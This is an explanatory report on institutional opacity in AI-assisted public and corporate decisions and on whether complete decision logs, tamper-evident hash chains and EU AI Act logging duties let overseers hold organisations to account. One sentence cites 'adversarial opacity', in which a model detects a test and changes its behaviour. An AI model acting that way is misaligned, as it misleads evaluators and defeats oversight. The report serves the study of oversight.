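# Institutional Opacity in AI Oversight and Whether Complete Decision Logging Removes It

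## What institutional opacity is and what a decision log records

Government agencies, insurers, banks and employers use automated systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a course of treatment or a job interview. Overseers are the people and bodies responsible for checking those decisions, such as courts, regulators, auditors and internal review teams. An overseer may fail to understand a decision because the model works in a way that even its engineers cannot explain, which is called model opacity. Institutional opacity is the part of an overseer's ignorance that arises because the organisation running the system never wrote the relevant fact down, left it with a supplier, or chose not to hand it over.

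One proposed remedy is to record every decision the system makes, so that an overseer can review any of them later. Sceptics answer that someone must read the records, often with little time or training, and that the organisation that keeps them has its own interests.

A dispute in American health insurance shows that the model can play only a small part in opacity. Cofone's June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a tool the insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. Journalists at STAT, a health news outlet, found that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. A US Senate investigation later found that the company's refusal rate for such care had more than doubled after the tool went live. According to the lawsuit against the company,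 roughly nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. Appealed cases are not a random sample, so the reversal rate is not the error rate for all refusals, but it was high enough to justify looking further. UnitedHealth had these figures in its own records the whole time, and nobody needed the tool's code to understand them. A federal court did not order the company to produce its internal documents until March 2026.

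### A term without a settled definition

Writers on the subject agree that some opacity comes from organisations, but they name and define it differently. In *The right to an explanation nobody can give*, Murphy (2026) uses "institutional opacity" for what results when an organisation relies on a process it cannot explain. He blames much of it on supply chains, in which so many vendors, subcontractors and integration partners contribute to an output that no party can trace its whole path to the caseworker. Murphy draws on five years of his company's evaluations of British public-sector systems, though he gives no figures, and the company also sells the kind of traceable platform he recommends. His definition also covers model opacity, so an agency with perfect records would still be opaque if it used an uninterpretable neural network.

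The Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem*, an essay on how American government buys and uses AI, distinguishes technical from political-economic opacity and notes that a system can be transparent to engineers but legally closed to the public. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) use "deliberate opacity" to mean an intentional lack of transparency. Organisations usually defend it by citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system once they know the rules. Cofone and Strandburg treat the organisation as an agent acting for a principal, the public, and argue that nobody should accept these defences at face value, because agents sometimes serve themselves and secrecy hides it when they do.

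Institutional opacity here means whatever an overseer cannot know because of how an organisation records, divides, holds or discloses information. It covers honest omissions as well as deliberate opacity, but excludes the inner workings of the model, which Murphy's broader usage includes.

The four verbs describe different failures. Recording fails when a manager changes a setting without writing down the reason. An organisation divides information when it splits the work among several bodies. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* describes this as a problem of "many hands", which partnerships between governments and companies create in Italy, Britain, Germany and Poland. Holding matters because legal rights to information often depend on who has the file. The US Freedom of Information Act covers only records that a government agency controls. After the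 space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of requests under the Act, but the Knight Institute's essay notes that the records of United Space Alliance, the contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle, were off-limits. The same rule often excludes software that an agency licenses from a vendor. nH Predict is an example of failed disclosure, because the company had recorded the facts and held them but did not release them.

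To separate institutional opacity from model opacity, suppose that everyone in the organisation and at its suppliers answered every question honestly, handed over every file, and had kept good notes at the time. Whatever the overseer still could not learn about why the model produced its output is model opacity. The boundary shifts a little depending on how much effort people make to find out. Cofone observes that engineers who cannot say why a model gave a particular answer can still say what data went in, how they tested the model and how often it errs. If a company blames complexity for not knowing the error rate but has never measured it, that gap is institutional.

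### Kinds of opacity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), the usual starting point, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people: intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run. In the third case, a mathematical procedure over very many variables does not correspond to any chain of reasons a person would recognise.

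*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies the three types of opacity to whole decision processes, not just models, and adds three more. It introduces unwitting opacity and takes strategic and inadvertent opacity from research on organisations by Stohl and colleagues. The types and causes in the table come from the paper, while the right-hand column sorts them by this report's definition above.

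| Type | Cause | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | The organisation conceals details for commercial reasons | Institution |
| Illiterate | The reader lacks the technical knowledge to follow the process | Reader |
| Intrinsic | Machine reasoning and human reasoning do not match | Model |
| Unwitting | Staff do not realise that the wider process matters for accountability, and keep no record of it | Institution |
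| Strategic | The organisation deliberately presents information in an inaccessible form | Institution, with an effect that depends on the reader |
| Inadvertent | The organisation presents information in an inaccessible form without meaning to | Institution, with an effect that depends on the reader |

Unwitting opacity is the least obvious of the six. Cobbe and colleagues use the term for cases where the people who design, buy and operate a system do not think to record its organisational side, perhaps because they think accountability means explaining the model. Nobody conceals anything, but a court that later asks why an agency bought the system, or what the agency expected it to do, finds no document.

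Strategic and inadvertent opacity are both forms of what Stohl and colleagues call the transparency paradox, in which too much visibility leaves people less informed. They differ only in intent. An overseer who receives forty thousand pages of unsorted output usually cannot tell whether someone meant to obscure the information, and has to read the same amount either way.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so a system can be opaque to one person but not to another. When a bank tells an applicant only that the system has decided, the decision is opaque to the applicant even though the bank could find the reasons. Müller calls this shallow opacity and distinguishes it from the standard black box, which the analysts do not understand either, and from deep opacity, which no analyst could remove. On this view, the same file can be clear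 to a software engineer and useless to a benefits lawyer. Illiterate opacity therefore depends partly on the reader, but also on the institution that chose the reader, decided how much training to pay for and set the number of hours.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) builds on Burrell but lists six forms of "governance opacity": proprietary, complexity, regulatory, epistemic, adversarial and self-referential. Some clearly fit the definition of institutional opacity used here, including proprietary opacity, which Burrell calls secrecy, and self-referential opacity, in which a company writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results. Adversarial opacity, in which a model detects a test and changes its behaviour, comes from the model. Regulatory opacity is harder to classify. It arises when standards bodies turn legal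 words such as "fairness" into technical specifications and alter their meaning, and the organisation running the system may have no part in this. Rost rates six cases using only his own judgement and presents the pattern he finds as hypotheses.

One item on Rost's list, complexity opacity, is missing from the table of Cobbe and colleagues. It occurs when each item is intelligible but there are too many for the overseer to handle. Rost's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its staff can review each device individually, but overseeing all of them strains an agency that is losing employees. Better presentation alone would not solve this. Rost proposes triage and delegation, but concedes that the agency would still leave some devices unreviewed.

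### What a decision log holds

A decision log is a time-ordered record of what an automated system received, did and produced. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written largely at the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines logs as any records generated by the use of an AI system. It sorts their possible contents into inputs (messages, instructions), outputs (answers, requests to use a tool), exchanges with the surrounding software (what the tool returned) and metadata such as times and error codes. Some logs also contain a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Whether one is available depends on the model and how the organisation has set it up.

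Logs differ a great deal in how much of this they keep, and the differences matter enough to need names.

- A *results-only log* holds the outputs: which claim, what date, approved or refused.
- A *complete log* holds, for every decision, the inputs, the outputs, the actions the system took, the version of the system that took them, and anything a human did to the case, such as overriding the result.
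- An *extended log* holds all of that plus the reasoning trace and the organisation's own decisions about the system: why it bought it, who set the thresholds, what managers knew about errors.

"Complete logging" therefore refers to the middle grade, although a fuller one exists, because a promise to record everything normally covers only what a machine can record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, from records *about* a system, which describe how people commissioned, built and monitored it. It also separates passive recording, which software does automatically, from active recording, which requires a person to write something down, such as a programmer's note on a code change. A complete log consists of records from the system, and software can capture nearly all of them passively. An extended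 log needs a model that produces a usable trace and managers who write down their reasons.

Completeness also requires that nobody deliberately leave out entries. Ordinary log analysis is less strict. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to remove incomplete runs and personal information where the purpose calls for it, which is sensible when measuring how well a model performs. But an overseer investigating a complaint may need the run that crashed halfway.

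### An invented benefits agency

In a hypothetical example, a public agency runs a system that decides 10,000 benefit claims a week, and it keeps a complete log. Two reviewers check the system's work, each reading for 30 hours a week. A case takes six minutes, so together they read 600 cases, or 6% of the total. Reading all 10,000 would take 1,000 hours a week and 34 reviewers.

One entry in the log, in full, looks like this:

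| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | No. 2,311 of the week; 3 March 2026, 10:42:01 |
| Claim | 26-118-4402, housing support, renewal |
| System version | Risk model 4.2; rule set 14 |
| Inputs | Claim form: household of three, rent £780 a month, earnings £1,150 a month. Previous award: £310 a month |
| Actions | 10:42:03, queried tax register; result: earnings of £1,150 in November, £1,150 in December, £1,690 in January. 10:42:05, queried address register; result: match |
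| Output | 10:42:07, risk score 0.74. Rule: refuse at 0.70 or above. Decision: refuse |
| Human intervention | None |
| Further action | 10:44:30, sent refusal letter R3 |

A results-only log would have kept the claim number, the date and the refusal. A reviewer can also see from the complete entry that the January figure differs from what the claimant declared, that no member of staff looked at the case before the letter went out, and which version of the rules applied.

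The entry still lacks two explanations. It doesn't show why the model turned these inputs into 0.74 rather than, say, 0.60. This is model opacity, and the agency's own engineers may not know the reason either. The entry also doesn't show why the agency refuses at 0.70. Suppose the limit was 0.80 under rule set 13, and managers lowered it in January to cut spending. This household would then have kept its benefit if it had applied a few months earlier. Someone at the agency knows why the limit changed, but the complete log records only a new version number. An extended log would also include the minutes of the meeting where managers made the change.

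### Why a record is not yet an account

People who ask for logs usually want accountability, and it is easy to confuse the two. Most of this literature uses a model of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum is whoever receives the explanation, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

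Account-giving on this model usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, often gives reasons. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum judges the conduct. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from merely supplying information because the actor could face a sanction, even if nobody imposes one. He prefers the softer word "consequences" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish, and because bad publicity can end a career without a court order. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into much the same steps and adds that the consequences can be positive.

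Bovens concludes that transparency is not sufficient for accountability. Open records may give a forum the information it needs, but they do not oblige any particular forum to examine them, or the actor to answer. Cobbe and colleagues, who apply his model to automated decisions, add that the usefulness of an account depends on who receives it. A regulator checking compliance with financial rules, a court assigning liability and a claimant who has lost her housing support need different information in different forms, and no account is meaningful if the forum cannot understand it. Under their proposal, reviewability, organisations would choose what to record with those audiences in mind.

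Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping in Norman England, where in 1085 William I required property holders to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. Subjects answered to the king, and the word only later came to mean that authorities answer to citizens. Entry 2,311 has more in common with the older arrangement, because most of its lines are about the claimant, including her household, her rent and her earnings in three separate months. The only information about the agency's own conduct is a rule number, a score and the word "none".

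To become an account in Bovens's sense, the log also needs an actor who must explain the decision and a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences. The actor would be the agency's management, since a risk model cannot owe anyone an explanation. The forum might be a benefits tribunal. The tribunal would need to ask why the limit is 0.70 and why nobody checked the January earnings before the refusal, and a manager would have to reply. The tribunal would also need the power to restore the payment, or at least to embarrass the agency into restoring it. The log makes these questions easier to ask, because without it the tribunal might never learn that rule set 14 existed. But the 9,400 entries a week that the two reviewers do not open have no forum unless a claimant appeals.

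## The case that complete logging removes institutional opacity

Suppose a caseworker, rather than a risk model, had refused the housing support claim in entry 2,311 after noticing the jump in January earnings and asking a colleague whether it looked like a new job. Three months later, a tribunal asks her why. She has decided several hundred claims since then and nobody wrote down the conversation, so her answer is partly guesswork.

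People who favour complete logging point out that courts and auditors have always had to deal with institutions that decide in unrecorded conversations and then forget them. If a machine makes the decision instead, the institution can store every step, and an overseer with a right to see those records no longer depends on anyone's memory. If the institution withholds them, the overseer at least knows that they exist and can ask a court to order their release. In its strongest form, the view holds that under complete logging, the only gaps left in an overseer's knowledge are records the institution is known to have withheld, which the law can deal with.

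### Why a machine can be easier to question than a person

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that preventing discrimination requires a way to detect it, which can be enormously difficult when people make the decisions. They accept that algorithms, as organisations now use them, can make discrimination more likely. But using an algorithm forces an organisation to be far more specific than human decision-makers usually are, which gives an investigator something to examine.

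A manager who turns down a woman for a sales job can give a plausible reason and may sincerely believe it, but he cannot reliably say whether he would have hired a man with the same CV. Statistics may not settle the question either. If the firm has hired ten salespeople in five years and twenty qualifications could matter, there are too few similar candidates to compare. But if a model ranked the applicants and the firm has kept a working copy, an investigator can change one field in the woman's application, run the model again, and repeat the test for every other applicant on file.

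Before training the model, the firm also had to choose which past employees it would learn from, what information about them it would receive, and which number would measure job performance, such as monthly sales or days attended. The firm can store all of this. If it claims to have chosen attendance because it values attendance above all, a lawyer can check the claim against years of performance reviews. An outside expert can train a second model on the same data, and if it predicts much better than the firm's, the gap may be a sign of carelessness or manipulation.

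Rerunning the model would help with entry 2,311 too. A reviewer could replace the January earnings of £1,690 with the declared £1,150, keep every other input the same and run version 4.2 again. If the score fell from 0.74 to 0.58, the refusal depended on the January figure, and the tribunal could ask whether that figure was right. The claimant would then know what to dispute without needing an explanation of the model's inner workings.

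Entry 2,311 gives the model's version number, 4.2, but doesn't contain the model, so a replay also requires a copy of that version that still runs, kept by the agency or its supplier. Search engines and advertising systems retrain so often that their operators may not store the exact version behind a given result, and models that generate text partly at random may answer differently when replayed. The test can also mislead, because changing the field for sex may not change the score if the model can infer sex from other fields, such as a career break. Storage, at least, is mostly a matter of cost, and legislators have imposed such costs before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required American firms to keep records of every transaction in the swaps market.

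### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The device would continuously record the robot's sensor readings and state. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who was responsible.

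*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. The robot should raise the alarm but doesn't, and a neighbour eventually finds her. Rose remembers nothing after the fall. The neighbour was too shocked to notice the robot, and the cleaner who had come earlier that day thinks it was in the living room but isn't sure. The robot's black box fills some of the gaps. Over the previous 24 hours, the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links the flat's sensors, including at the time of the fall, and had asked aloud for help reconnecting. Its camera and navigation sensors were also producing faulty data.

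The investigators needed the black box to learn this, but they also needed the interviews to explain it. The black box has no record of the fall because the robot never detected it. The most likely reason for the faulty sensors comes from the cleaner, who mentions that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex requires. Winfield and his co-authors invented the accident, including what each witness forgot, so the case illustrates how a recorder could help but is not evidence of how often it would.

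*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for the device, which must store the robot's name, its manufacturer, and contact details for the person responsible for it. Entry 2,311, by contrast, names nobody at the benefits agency. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. Operational records can include motor commands, camera images, sound, and a code for each decision with the reason for it. But the draft makes all of these optional and requires little in these records beyond timestamps and a checksum, so a device could comply without recording any decisions.

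The recorder also has a fixed capacity and overwrites its oldest records when full. Aircraft recorders work the same way and typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, while those in cars may hold as little as 30 seconds. That is enough for a crash, which people usually notice at once. An agency would have to keep its records for much longer, because a claimant may not appeal for months and an error that affects thousands of people may go unnoticed for years.

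Aviation has professional investigators as well as recorders. In a post for bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, Jirotka writes that the black box is a safety mechanism only as part of a social process of investigation. That process works in aviation partly because it is kept separate from blame. Winfield and colleagues explain that investigators may use what they collect after a major air accident only to improve safety, and nobody may use it to punish individuals or sue companies. A benefits tribunal cannot offer the agency's staff the same protection, because its job is to decide whether the agency acted wrongly.

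### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record their own conduct as well as how a system operates, from the first proposal to buy it to the last investigation of it. They take the idea from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing decisions by public bodies generally ask whether officials followed a proper process rather than whether the outcome was right. Officials must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, must not appear biased, and must not hand the whole decision to someone else. They have no general duty to give reasons, so courts have long supervised officials whose minds they cannot inspect. Cobbe and colleagues argue that courts could supervise opaque models in much the same way, by checking which data the developers chose, what went into a decision and how staff used the result.

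The framework has four stages. At *commissioning*, managers record why they want the system, what it will replace and what risks they foresee, and they keep the minutes, tender documents and contracts. The contracts should give the buyer the right to audit the supplier and demand information from it. In an Australian case the paper cites, an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rent subsidies because a third party owned the system and intellectual property law protected it.

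During *model building*, developers record where the data came from, how they filled in missing values, which models they tried and discarded, and how they tested the one they kept. They should also write down what they mean by words like "fair". The paper's example is an American model for predicting reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice no model could satisfy both definitions of fairness, so a reviewer needs to know which one the developers chose and why.

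The *decision-making* stage covers the contents of a complete log, as well as staff training, operating manuals and the consequences of each decision. Cobbe and colleagues insist that these records must show what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from the official procedure. At the last stage, *investigation*, the organisation records its audits, their findings and any resulting changes. It also records what information it disclosed, to whom and on what legal basis.

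Cobbe and colleagues say that record-keeping this broad could "substantially" address intentional opacity, where organisations conceal their processes, and unwitting opacity, where they do not think to document them. The claim is easier to accept for unwitting opacity, because a list of stages reminds staff to record things they would have overlooked. A company can keep excellent records and refuse to release them, as happened with nH Predict, so records reduce intentional opacity only if somebody can compel disclosure. The paper does not test its proposed framework on a working system, so "substantially" is an informed expectation.

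They do not claim that records would remove opacity altogether, and they advise against recording everything because it would take vast amounts of storage, put the privacy of vulnerable people at risk and give reviewers more material than they could sift through. They accept that even well-chosen records may miss the wider business context and questions of power, and that the records will achieve little unless someone can act on them.

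Few people claim without qualification that complete logging removes institutional opacity. Jirotka wants an investigation to accompany the recorder, and Cobbe and colleagues want both selection and enforcement.

### Records that are hard to alter

Records are of little use if the organisation can secretly edit them before anyone asks to see them. A tamper-evident log partly solves this problem by using cryptography to let outsiders detect later changes to its entries.

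The usual method is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length, which works as a fingerprint of the text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint. Changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches an existing fingerprint. In a chain, the software computes each new fingerprint from the new entry joined to the previous fingerprint:

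$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the latest entry, $h_{n-1}$ the previous fingerprint, $H$ the hash function and $h_n$ the new fingerprint. The two bars mean joining the texts end to end. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry before it.

Suppose the agency's log had only three entries. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters. Real ones are often 64 characters long.

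| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim A: score 0.31, approve | 0000 | 91ad |
| 2 | Claim B: score 0.74, refuse | 91ad | e27b |
| 3 | Claim C: score 0.52, approve | e27b | 3f08 |

Claim B is the household from entry 2,311. A manager wants to hide that the household lost its benefit only because the limit had fallen from 0.80 to 0.70. He changes its score to 0.84, which would have meant refusal under either limit. This changes the fingerprint of entry 2 to 77c4. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, e27b, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. If he corrects entry 3 as well, the final fingerprint changes from 3f08 to b619.

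An agency with full control of the log could make all these changes and still present an unbroken chain. To rule this out, the agency has to give its latest fingerprint to an outsider regularly. If the national audit office received 3f08 on the evening of 3 March, the altered log's fingerprint, b619, will not match it. The auditors can hold the fingerprint without seeing anybody's claim.

A match proves that nobody has changed, removed, inserted or reordered any entry since the agency handed over the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true. If the tax register reported £1,690 by mistake, the chain preserves the mistake. If someone made a decision by telephone and never logged it, the chain shows no break. The agency can also rewrite entries made after the last handover undetected, so an agency that sends its fingerprint weekly has up to a week to alter the newest ones. A mismatch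 shows that something changed, but not who changed it or why.

The draft standard from Winfield and colleagues gives weaker protection. Each record has its own checksum, which uses a non-cryptographic hash function and does not depend on the previous record. The checksum detects accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum to match.

### Logging in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, writes part of this view into law by requiring logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. Under the Act, a system's *provider* is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. If the invented agency were in an EU country, it would be the deployer, and the company that sold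 it the risk model would be the provider.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None for keeping the logs |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use | None |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |
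| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance | The system's lifetime |

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and a year later for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

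Article 12 requires less than complete logging. The system must be able to record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. None of the five articles requires tamper-evident logs, such as hash chains.

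Providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose makes that appropriate, though other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Each is responsible only for the logs it controls. If the risk model runs on the provider's servers, the agency may have few of the logs, and a claimant's lawyer must first work out whom to ask. If six months counted as appropriate for housing support, the agency could delete entry 2,311 in early September.

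No article in the table requires anyone to read the logs. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge notice malfunctions, avoid relying too readily on the output, and override or stop the system. It covers supervision while the system is running, and a provider can build in controls that nobody at the agency uses. Article 72 comes closer, because the provider must actively analyse the system's performance and check that it still complies with the Act. That analysis may include logs, but the article does not require anyone to review individual entries, and the provider is also the company that sells the system.

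An agency that stored its 10,000 entries a week for six months and then deleted them unopened could still comply with Article 26(6), if six months was long enough for the system's purpose. Articles 26(5) and 21 go a little further. The first requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and the second lets regulators request logs from providers but does not require regulators to do so.

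## The case that institutional opacity survives complete logging

Critics of complete logging argue that an overseer could stay ignorant even if an agency kept all its log entries and somebody was trying to use them. This is a harder problem than an agency deleting its logs unopened and learning nothing from them, which a stricter law could fix.

Two separate arguments support the claim that institutional opacity survives complete logging. The first is that readers have limited time and knowledge, which would be a problem even if the institution had nothing to hide. The second is that the institution decides what information passes between its offices and what it releases to outsiders, which would limit even a reader with unlimited time. Better search tools might answer the first argument without answering the second.

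### Attention is scarcer than storage

The argument about readers goes back at least to Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Simon compared information to his neighbours' rabbits. The neighbours had bought a male and a female for their daughter, and the neighbourhood was soon rich in rabbits and poor in lettuce. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints this and other passages from the essay, including Simon's claim that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He used to suggest that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

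The benefits agency can store another entry for almost nothing, but a reviewer needs six minutes to read it. Suppose the agency adds reasoning traces and records of management meetings to the log, and each case then takes twelve minutes. In their combined 60 hours a week, the two reviewers can read 300 cases instead of 600, or 3% of the total. The extra detail helps them find out why one household lost its benefit. But if they pick cases at random to look for a fault that affects one claim in a thousand, they will come across it about every 23 days instead of every 12.

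Simon thought people were bad at making this trade. They had grown up with stories of Abraham Lincoln walking miles to borrow a book, and they believed nobody should ever turn information away. Requiring an agency to record everything appeals to the same instinct.

### How more records can tell an outsider less

Simon argues that extra information uses up attention. Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016), in *Managing Opacity*, go further and argue that it can reduce what an outsider knows. They distinguish *visibility* from *transparency*. Information is visible when somebody has recorded and stored it (availability), its owner allows others to see it (approval), and outsiders can find and interpret it (accessibility). An organisation is transparent when outsiders can follow the activity and decisions that led to a result.

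Outsiders can use a record only if they know it exists, understand how the organisation has filed it, have the skill to read it, and can get it without too much effort. A logging rule ensures none of these. In the early 1970s the library of the London School of Economics had three separate catalogues, one of which listed books in the order they had arrived, so anyone looking for a book in that part of the collection had to go through the titles one by one. A decision log is also in chronological order, and has to be searched the same way until somebody builds an index.

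In the transparency paradox, transparency rises with visibility and then falls, although most people assume it rises steadily. Tired readers may start ignoring important and trivial items alike. An organisation that wants to obscure something can also brief selected people in advance, so that they think they already know what the full record contains when they see it. For example, the benefits agency might truthfully tell reporters on Monday that rule set 14 had cut overpayments, then on Tuesday publish about 260,000 accurate entries covering six months.

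*Managing Opacity* is theoretical and its curve has no numbers, so an agency can't use it to determine whether 10,000 entries a week is past the peak. The paradox is also less surprising than it sounds, because Stohl and colleagues count effort as part of accessibility. An archive that takes months to search was therefore never very visible by their definition. Visibility is high and transparency low only when a reader can retrieve any item immediately but can't tell which ones matter.

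### Seeing is not knowing

A reader with plenty of time and a well-organised file may still misunderstand it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, trace the history of transparency as an ideal and set out ten limits on applying it to algorithms. They object to the assumption, often unexamined in calls for transparency, that people who can see a system will therefore know how it works and be able to govern it.

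Entry 2,311 shows a reviewer that the tax register reported earnings of £1,690 in January, but not whether the money was a pay rise, a Christmas bonus, two pay days in one month or a clerical mistake. She has to contact the employer to find out. She also has to know the rules on fluctuating income, which aren't in the entry, to judge whether a household should lose its benefit over one odd month.

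In the June 2026 United Nations University essay *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that company dashboards, like the files Müller describes, can be clear to one reader and opaque to another. Marwala also warns of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. If overseers begin counting how often the "human intervention" field contains "none", managers can tell staff to click a button marked "reviewed" before each letter goes out, which will make the log look better without helping the households. Marwala offers no data on how often this happens.

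### Indexes, summaries and better-matched readers

Simon himself supplied much of the reply. He held that a computer or a new office reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A good information system should cut the time a manager spends receiving information. On this view, a log that nobody can read through is badly designed, and its owner can redesign it.

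An index would help the benefits agency a great deal. Each entry records the rule applied, so reviewers who sort the refusals by rule set will see that the limit fell in January. They can then search for every claim refused since then that scored between the new limit and the old one. Suppose there are 400 a week. Reading them would take 40 of the reviewers' 60 hours and would cover every household that lost its benefit because of the new limit. A random sample of 600 cases would include about 24 of these households.

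The agency can also fit the records to the reader, as Cobbe and colleagues recommend, with a one-page summary for a claimant and a table of scores and outcomes for a statistician. Such changes can save a lot of effort. Stohl and colleagues give the example of professors' salaries at American public universities, which states have long made public. People once had to travel to the statehouse and look through a binder to see them, but now they can search a website.

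This is a good answer to the problem of volume, but it has limits. The reviewer found the 400 households only because she thought of sorting by rule set. Stohl and colleagues observe that people without a guide to what exists often don't know what they are missing, and an index helps most when they already suspect something. An index also does little for the problem Ananny and Crawford raise, because no search will reveal why the January earnings went up if nobody recorded the reason. Only experiments can settle how well real readers do with real logs.

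### Structural secrecy

The argument about the institution starts with what happens inside it, before any outsider asks for anything. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape.

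Engineers had found and documented damage to these seals after earlier flights. Vaughan rejects the idea that managers knew the danger and gambled anyway. She uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's structure and procedures keep its members from knowing and understanding what is going on, even when nobody intends to hide anything.

Part of the trouble was the division of labour. A contractor in Utah, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters, a NASA centre in Alabama supervised the contractor, and officials in Houston and Washington ran the programme. People who did not work on the joint had to rely on the judgement of those who did. Before each flight, the engineers' findings went through a series of increasingly senior reviews. Each review covered more of the shuttle, which left less time for any one component, and by the last one, pages of analysis had been reduced to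 a brief statement that the risk was acceptable. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued by telephone that it was too cold to fly, but their managers overruled them, and the officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

The same thing could happen at the benefits agency without anyone making a false statement. The reviewers find 24 doubtful refusals in a week and describe each one. Their team leader reports concerns about 4% of the sample, below the agency's tolerance of 5%. The director's monthly summary shows a green mark beside "decision quality". All 24 descriptions are still on file, but the director, who can change the limit, has no reason to ask for them.

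Vaughan's evidence comes from one accident, which can show how structural secrecy works but not how common it is. Her account still poses a problem for supporters of complete logging, because NASA wrote a great deal down.

### The decision-maker as an interested party

Structural secrecy requires no bad motive, but motives often make it worse. Cofone and Strandburg, who treat public agencies and many private firms as agents of the public, explain why. Disclosure brings the organisation lawsuits, bad publicity, less freedom to act and more exposure to competitors. Its benefits, such as fairer decisions and greater public trust, go mostly to other people. An organisation that considers only its own interests will therefore disclose too little, even if everyone who works there is decent.

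The same incentives affect how an organisation builds the system. Because outsiders can't easily tell how hard it has tried to avoid errors, it can save money by tolerating avoidable ones. It may also work hardest on the errors that attract blame. Cofone and Strandburg's example is a court system deciding whom to release before trial. The public will hear about a released defendant who commits another crime, but few people will notice a defendant who was jailed unnecessarily.

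Cofone and Strandburg argue that automating individual decisions moves the discretion of self-interested people to an earlier point, when somebody designs or buys the system. Amazon once developed a tool to screen job applicants and trained it on its own past hiring, which had favoured men, so the tool put women at a disadvantage. The bias had previously come from many decisions by individual managers, but in the tool it came from one choice about training data. A complete log of such a tool's decisions could contain thousands of entries about applicants and nothing about that choice.

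### Staged disclosure to different audiences

Cofone and Strandburg accept that gaming and copying by rivals are sometimes real risks. They therefore propose *differentiated disclosure*, under which the law specifies what an organisation must reveal, to whom and when, rather than requiring it to publish everything.

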